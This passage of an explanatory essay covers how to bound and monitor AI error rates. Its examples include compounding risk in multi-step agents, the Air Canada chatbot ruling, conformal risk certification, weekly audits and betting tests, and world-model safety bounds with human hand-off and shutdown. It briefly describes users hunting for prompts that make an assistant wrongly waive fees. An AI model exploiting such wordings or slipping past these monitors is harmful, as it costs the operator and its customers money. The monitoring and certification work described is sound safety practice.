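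The claim also depends on what "severe" means. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 in 100,000. These limits are equal, so a hospital would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know what each rate covers.

### How risk grows with use

An error rate of 0.1% sounds low for a single answer, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* steps goes wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

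| Steps | 0.1% risk per step | 0.001% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk of an error in a 1,000-step task to 1%, each step must fail no more than about once in 100,000 runs, which is the reliability Pieces claimed for its summaries. Confirming that rate by testing steps individually would again take 300,000 cases without an error.

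Steps are rarely independent. If they tend to fail together, the risk for the whole task is lower than the table shows, and could be as low as 0.1% for every entry in the first column. The sum of the steps' risks is an upper bound whether or not the steps are independent, as it was for the stages of a search. For 100 steps at 0.1% each, the sum is 10%, close to the figure for independent steps. For 1,000 steps it is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

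Testing complete tasks avoids the problem. If 3,000 randomly chosen tasks all end correctly, the risk per task is below 0.1%, regardless of how the steps depend on each other. Checking the work along the way also helps. If a checker catches 99% of errors and the system then repairs them or stops, a 0.1% risk per step falls to 0.001%.

When an assistant serves separate customers, the number of errors usually matters more than the chance of at least one error. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month with a 0.1% error rate will give ten wrong answers a month on average, whether or not the errors are independent.

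### What a wrong answer costs

One of those wrong answers could resemble the one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,630 and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

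Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another, so a correct link doesn't excuse a wrong statement. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show that a language model hallucinated. The legal test was whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate, and the same test would apply to a language model's statements.

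An airline can estimate its losses by multiplying the rate of each kind of error by its cost. Here are made-up figures for 10,000 answers from the refund assistant:

| Error | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong city for an airport code | 100 | $1 | $100 |
| $75 fee wrongly waived | 20 | $75 | $1,500 |
| $75 fee wrongly charged | 10 | $75 | $750 |
| Invented rule that leads a customer to buy a ticket | 2 | $800 | $1,600 |

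The two invented rules make up 1.5% of the errors but about 40% of the cost. Their rate is also the hardest to measure. To show that such errors happen in no more than 2 answers in 10,000, the airline needs 15,000 graded answers without one. With only 3,000 such answers, the limit rises to 10 in 10,000, and the possible cost rises from $1,600 to $8,000.

Limiting the damage from errors may be cheaper than grading more answers. If software sends every payment above $100 to a human agent, no error in an automatic payment can cost more than $100. Similarly, the airline can have the assistant display the original text of a rule instead of describing it. The airline should also count money lost by customers, even though most of them will never go to a tribunal.

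### When the limit stops applying

All of these limits assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. If the airline knows roughly how much the mix can change, it can adjust the limits. The total error rate is the sum of each kind of question's frequency times its error rate, so if no kind becomes more than *k* times as frequent, the total can't grow more than *k*-fold. If a storm raises the share of questions about delays from 9% to 50%, *k* is about 5.5, and a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.55%.

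This works only if the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before. If the airline introduces a new fare after the test, the test contains no questions about it, so no value of *k* is large enough.

Users who look for failures break the assumption in a different way. If a passenger finds a wording that gets the fee waived and posts it online, a question that made up one in a million test cases could soon make up one in ten of the questions users ask. Then *k* is 100,000 and the limit is useless. A structural guarantee, such as a program that always takes the price from the booking record, still holds.

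The old result also no longer applies when the model is updated, even if the questions stay the same. The airline can save work by running the old test questions through the new version and grading only the answers that have changed. But if developers have used those questions to improve the system, the airline needs new ones.

### Certified limits for systems that search

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) derives limits of this kind for systems that retrieve text before answering. The developer chooses the settings, such as how many examples to retrieve, and runs the system on a calibration set. Each answer gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and a formula turns the average score into an upper limit on risk that holds at a chosen confidence level. If every score is zero, this formula reduces to the one for a clean test.

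Kang and colleagues also give a limit for cases where the questions change. It uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. For a system with a 0.1% error rate on a very large calibration set, the limit rises to about 3% at a distance of 0.1. The limit is that high because a shift of this size could mean that 2% of the questions are entirely new and the system gets them all wrong. The airline would also have to know the distance, which it can't measure for questions it hasn't yet received.

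In experiments with Llama-2-7B, the limits on risk held, and retrieval lowered them. The risk score was one minus ROUGE-L, which measures how far the words of an answer match a reference text in the same order. "The $75 fee applies" and "The $75 fee never applies" match closely by this measure, so a low certified risk doesn't mean few hallucinations. There is also a proof that retrieval lowers the limit with high probability, but it covers only a simplified one-layer model, with a search that does better than chance and a large enough collection of examples.

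Later work has made the conditions clearer. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lets the developer count an answer as a failure if any of its claims lacks support, and states that it certifies only the risk measured by the chosen grading rule. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that its method must be recalibrated when the questions change, and that the method's premise does not hold when the search fails.

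The average error can also stay within a limit while the error in one domain exceeds it. *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (Manoharan, 2026) studied searches that return relevant text from the wrong domain, such as a partner airline's refund rules. Across a thousand resampled calibration sets, a method that controlled only the average exceeded the limit for the worst domain every time, while a method with a limit for each domain never did.

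No certificate can make up for a model that is wrong too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of questions on which a system must abstain. If the model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the target for the answers it gives is α, the minimum is:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that is wrong on 24% of questions must abstain on at least 15.6% of them to bring the error rate among its answers down to 10%. This minimum assumes a perfect confidence score, so that the system abstains only on questions it would have got wrong. Real scores are worse, so real systems have to abstain more. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) notes that earlier methods for retrieval systems, including C-RAG, don't certify a minimum share of questions answered.

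### Checking the system while it runs

Once the assistant is in use, the airline can have software pick answers at random each week for people to grade. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers who receive too much money rarely complain, and those who wrongly pay the $75 fee may not know they could have avoided it.

An audit of 100 answers a week will quickly detect a large change. If a new fare pushes the error rate to 5%, the first audit has a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the rate rises to only 1%, the chance is 63%.

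If the airline calculates a 95% limit every week for a year, two or three of the 52 limits may be too low by chance. To be 95% confident that all 52 are high enough, it can allow each one a failure probability of 5%/52. The rule of three then becomes roughly a rule of seven, so claiming "below 0.1%" would take about 7,000 clean answers each week.

A betting game gives a limit that the airline can check after every graded answer. Kotte uses such games to decide whether a system meets its target. In a simple version, the airline starts with a stake of $1 and bets that the error rate is below 1%. Each right answer multiplies the stake by 1.005, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.505. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and if it is higher, the airline loses on average. In either case, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20,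 however long the game goes on. The airline can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches $20 and claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

The betting test needs 601 right answers if there are no mistakes, compared with 299 for a test of fixed size. Each mistake raises the number needed by about 137 but doesn't end the test. The result applies only to the period tested, so the airline has to start again after a change. Betting in the opposite direction provides an alarm, because the stake then grows when errors become too common.

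Kotte also tested systems calibrated on one dataset and then used on another, where their error rate exceeded the target. A fixed confidence threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 such cases, as did thresholds that updated as results came in. A monitor that received a grade for every answer correctly certified none of the 16. Where the target was achievable, it still accepted 65% to 97% of the answers. Few companies can grade every answer, but these results are good evidence that a system needs fresh grades to detect a change.

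### Limits from a model of the world

Sampling can't show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Nobody can run an agent that controls a power grid three million times to show that it causes a blackout in fewer than one in a million trials. An alternative is to calculate the risk of each action from a description of how the world works.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to bound the risk that an AI system's action causes harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The system keeps a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. Before acting, it calculates the chance of harm under every theory that is still plausible and takes the highest as its bound. If the true theory starts with probability *w*, there is at most a 5% chance that its probability will ever fall below 0.05*w*, so the system can drop theories below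 that level with little risk of losing the true one.

For flight 218, the list might have four possible causes of the delay, each with a starting probability of 25%. The cut-off is then 1.25%. If the evidence points to bad weather but a failed pump still has a probability of 3%, the system hasn't ruled out the pump. Charging the fee would be wrong if the pump caused the delay, so the system should pass the case to a human agent. This limit applies to the particular passenger, unlike an average error rate.

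*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets that specification. This extends the approach of Anthropic's proofs, which covered software running on a modelled processor, to the physical world.

The main objection is that nobody has verified the world model. If a missing crew caused the delay and the model's list of causes doesn't include that, the calculation can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Unlike patients and power grids, processors are designed to follow a specification. Supporters can reply that a model only has to be cautious, not complete, and that operators can shut the system down when events contradict the model. A shutdown helps if the first sign of trouble is small. Sampling needs no theory of why errors happen, but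 it relies on the future resembling the test. The airline can use a world model for its written fare rules, which it controls, and random audits for everything else.

### What regulators and insurers want to see

The Texas settlement doesn't require any particular error rate. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Pieces must also give customers documentation of the product's known risks, limitations and likely misuses. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) adds that the documentation must include what users need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy", and suggests that buyers use the settlement's terms as a list of questions for other suppliers. The obligations run through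 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state, according to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024). The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers will have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured that accuracy.

Insurers also need a measurement of a system's initial performance. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Armilla, a start-up, had launched insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI errors. The policy pays only if a system performs worse than initially expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Distribution shift is an obvious concern for companies that sell such cover. Lin and colleagues, who developed the reweighting method for conformal prediction, include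 three researchers from the reinsurer Munich Re.

The airline could defend a claim like this: "In October, the assistant answered 72% of refund questions. We graded 3,750 of those answers, chosen at random from different bookings, and found no wrong amounts. Our graders catch about 80% of errors, so we estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers gave a wrong amount." It would have to attach its definition of a wrong amount, the model version, and the evidence for the 80% figure.
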